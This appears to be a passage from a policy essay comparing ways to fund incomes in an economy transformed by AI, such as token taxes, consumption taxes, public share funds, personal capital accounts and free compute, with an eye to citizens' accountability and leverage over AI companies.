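Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that a basic income might become necessary, paid for by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the tax on capital gains (Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026)). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends basic income and public funds only if unemployment reaches unprecedented levels. It recommends milder steps such as wage insurance at around 5% unemployment, and mainly expanded unemployment insurance at 10%.

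This order makes sense for helping people who lose their jobs, but it is risky for accountability because people would negotiate the terms of a permanent income after losing much of their bargaining power. A country could instead create a legal right to a payment earlier, at a token amount, and increase the amount only if needed.

Another option is to tax the use of AI, for example with a token tax, which charges for each unit of text that an AI model processes. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) finds that sharing the revenue from such a tax equally can reduce inequality more in the short run than a tax on capital in general, given that people own AI more unequally than other capital. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) concludes that taxing AI becomes worthwhile once office workers start to consider switching to manual jobs.

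The strongest objection to a token tax is that it also falls on AI used to produce other goods and services. If a hospital uses AI to read scans, the tax makes treatment more expensive. The economists Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, therefore want governments to distinguish such uses from final services, such as a chatbot someone uses at home.

One proposal is to tax consumption while people still buy most of what the economy produces. Such a tax reaches anyone who spends money, whether it came from wages, shares or land, and doesn't penalize saving. It has an advantage for accountability because people without jobs would still pay it. To make them notice the tax, shops could add it at the register and print it on the receipt, as American shops usually do. But if most people's money came from the government, the tax would only return part of the government's own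 payments. If people stopped buying things in protest, the government could recover most of the lost revenue by paying out less.

Korinek and Lockwood also see a good case for taxing rents on things nobody can produce more of, such as land, radio spectrum or orbital slots for satellites. Taxing these rents doesn't reduce the supply. Owners can't move these things abroad, so a government that taxed them would have less need to please AI companies.

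Consumption taxes could fail if a few owners reinvested nearly everything their AI systems earned. Korinek and Lockwood model this as an AI entity that owns all the capital, while people live on what the government takes from it. The government should take

$$\tau = 1 - \beta$$

of the entity's resources each year, where $\beta$ is how much people value consumption next year compared with this year. If $\beta$ is 0.96, the rate is 4%.

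Suppose the entity has 120 left after spending on its own goals, and whatever it keeps grows by 20% a year. If people receive 4% of what is left each year, they get 4.8 the first year and 5.5 the next. At 30%, they get 36 and then 30, because the capital shrinks. From the eighth year on, the 4% rate pays more than the 30% rate. Under a different assumption about people's preferences, the best rate is about 11%, which is still low.

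The model assumes that the government can always collect the tax. At 4%, the entity's resources grow by about 15% a year, so they would quadruple in ten years. A patient government would be letting the taxpayer it most needed to control grow richer. That may be a good reason to tax above the formula's rate, at least until the government knows it can still collect.

### Shares and computing in each person's name

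President Trump said in June 2026 that he wanted to make Americans partners in AI companies. Vice President JD Vance said Trump preferred "pre-distribution" to giving away cash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*. Pre-distribution here means giving people assets before the gains arrive. The United States already has a small scheme of this kind, in which the government puts $1,000 into investment accounts, known as Trump accounts, for babies born from 2025 to 2028 (Fortune (2025)). Anthropic proposes opening capital accounts to more people and letting the accounts hold stakes in AI companies as well as index funds.

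If $1,000 is invested at a child's birth and grows 5% a year, it will be worth about $2,400 when she turns 18. Withdrawing 4% of that a year would give her $96. That income would be safer from officials than a government check, but far too little to live on.

Some proposals would give people AI instead of money. OpenAI wants access to AI to be as basic as literacy or electricity, and it has given a grant to a project to develop a "Right to AI". In 2024 Altman suggested that everyone might get a share of a future model's computing power, which they could use, sell or give away.

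Giving people a share of computing comes closest to keeping them economically useful, which is what Drago and Laine want most. *The Intelligence Curse* compares bronze, which was so scarce that a small elite in chariots dominated the battlefield, with iron, which armed whole armies and spread power more widely. Cheap AI might spread power in the same way. But unlike the owner of an iron sword, people would still depend on the supplier, because the company that provides the computing could raise the price, watch how they use it or cut them off. And if AI can do a job without a person, most people would probably sell their share, so in practice they would just be receiving another payment.

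### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | How the money flows | Who could stop or change it | Would recipients pay tax? | Firms the state would depend on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public fund with AI shares | Companies give shares to a fund, and the legislature pays out part of its value | The legislature, every year | Perhaps on the payment, as Alaskans pay federal tax on theirs | A few large ones, or thousands if the fund diversified |
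| Tax on AI companies or AI use, paid out as basic income | Companies pay the treasury, which pays citizens | The legislature, by changing the tax or the payment | Little, unless they also paid other taxes | A handful |
| Consumption tax | Shops collect it, and the treasury spends it or pays it out | The legislature | Yes, whenever they bought something | Many directly, but few if AI firms funded most people's spending |
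| Shares in people's own names | Companies pay dividends into personal accounts | The companies, or the legislature by taxing dividends | Yes, on dividends or gains | As many as the accounts invested in |
| Free access to AI | Companies provide computing, perhaps at public expense | The companies, or whoever paid them | Only on what they earned with it | The few with enough data centers |

A legislature could undo any of these proposals, but they differ in how much it would have to do and whether citizens would hear about it. A tax on a handful of AI companies looks worst for accountability, because those companies could bargain as a group while recipients paid almost nothing. Sanders's bill does limit the companies' threat to move abroad. A company that moved its legal home would in many cases still count as American, for instance if its old shareholders kept more than half of it. But a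 company that already did substantial business in the new country could still move there and stop counting as American.

### The same payment, made two ways

Suppose a country has 100 million adults and a $20 trillion fund that earns 5% a year. The fund earns $1 trillion a year, or $10,000 per adult. Public services cost $300 billion a year.

Under a yearly vote, the legislature keeps $300 billion and pays each adult $7,000. Under ownership, each adult has shares worth $200,000 and receives $10,000, which leaves the same $7,000 after 30% income tax.

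| What happens | Adult keeps under a yearly vote | Adult keeps with owned shares |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary year | $7,000 | $7,000 |
| Legislators want $100 billion more | $6,000, after a vote on the budget | $6,000, after a vote to raise the tax to 40% |
| Legislators can't agree on anything | $0 | $7,000 |
| The fund's income halves | Anything from $0 to $5,000 | $3,500, and services get $150 billion |

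Ownership changes what happens when legislators do nothing, though a determined majority could still take another $1,000. The US government shutdown in late 2025 disrupted food aid for about 42 million people, but Social Security pensions went out as usual because a permanent law authorizes them. Sanders's payments would need a new vote every year, so they would be more like food aid.

Owned shares also make it harder to punish individuals. A legislature could leave convicted protesters out of next year's payment, but taking their shares would mean a court fight over property. Unless the government deducted the tax in advance, people could also refuse to pay it. If a fifth refused, the government would lose $60 billion, a fifth of its budget for services.

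But people might sell their shares, as many Russians sold their vouchers. If half the country did, that half would gain from taxing the other half's dividends, and the country would lose the shared interest that protects the income. The government could prevent this by letting people spend the dividends but not sell the shares. The shares would then be more like a pension than property, so their protection would depend on how the law was written.

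### What the proposals leave out

Sanders's bill includes a finding that AI is built on the collective knowledge of humanity and that its wealth must benefit humanity, but the bill's payments go to Americans. The same $350 billion a year would come to about $43 for each person in the world, which matters in a country where many people live on a few dollars a day. Anthropic says its framework focuses on the United States because it is an American company, and that it hopes to discuss the questions with other governments. The Windfall Trust plans an international working group, which is useful, but it has no money to distribute. OpenAI's grants total $1 million across 14 projects, plus up to $1 million in credits for using its models.

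A country without AI companies could tax foreign AI services, as many countries already tax foreign streaming services. It could also buy shares in AI companies through a public fund while it still has other revenue, which would be safer than waiting for a gift.

The proposals also barely address the political power of the companies that would pay. Leading the Future, a group whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million to influence American elections. Sanders's bill does not limit political spending by AI companies, although the commission could use its votes to oppose such spending. Goldman (2026) reports that critics called OpenAI's ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism", meaning that generous talk about sharing wealth distracts from the lack of rules. That charge seems too strong, since OpenAI calls for regulation in the same paper,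 but a company that offers to fund people's income will be harder to regulate whatever its motives.

### Keeping leverage without work

In Denmark and Sweden, funds linked to unions run unemployment insurance, which gives people a reason to stay members after losing a job. A similar organization could handle AI payments and take members' cases to court. Sanders's proposal would reserve one of the seven commission seats for a representative of labor, but the Senate majority leader would draw up the list of candidates. Letting members elect that person would give them a more direct way to punish poor service.

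Voters can also keep a say over the money itself. In 1999 Alaska's politicians asked voters whether to spend some of the Permanent Fund's earnings on government, and about 83% said no. The vote was only advisory, yet it helped protect the earnings for almost two decades. Citizens' assemblies, whose members are ordinary people picked at random, could prepare such votes. Companies would find it hard to win members over in advance, because nobody would know who they were. Ireland convened an assembly of 99 citizens that recommended legalizing abortion, and 66% of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum that politicians had to obey. In France, by contrast, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate assembly "without filter", but the government and parliament weakened many of them.

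Switzerland's federal government may collect income tax and value-added tax only until 2035 unless voters renew that power, as 84% did in 2018. A country could apply the same rule to AI revenue, so that the government's right to keep any of it lapsed every ten years unless voters renewed it. Officials would then need citizens' consent for the budget even if they didn't need citizens' work. But voters would have to realistically be able to refuse, and few would dare to if the same vote also decided whether they got their own payments.
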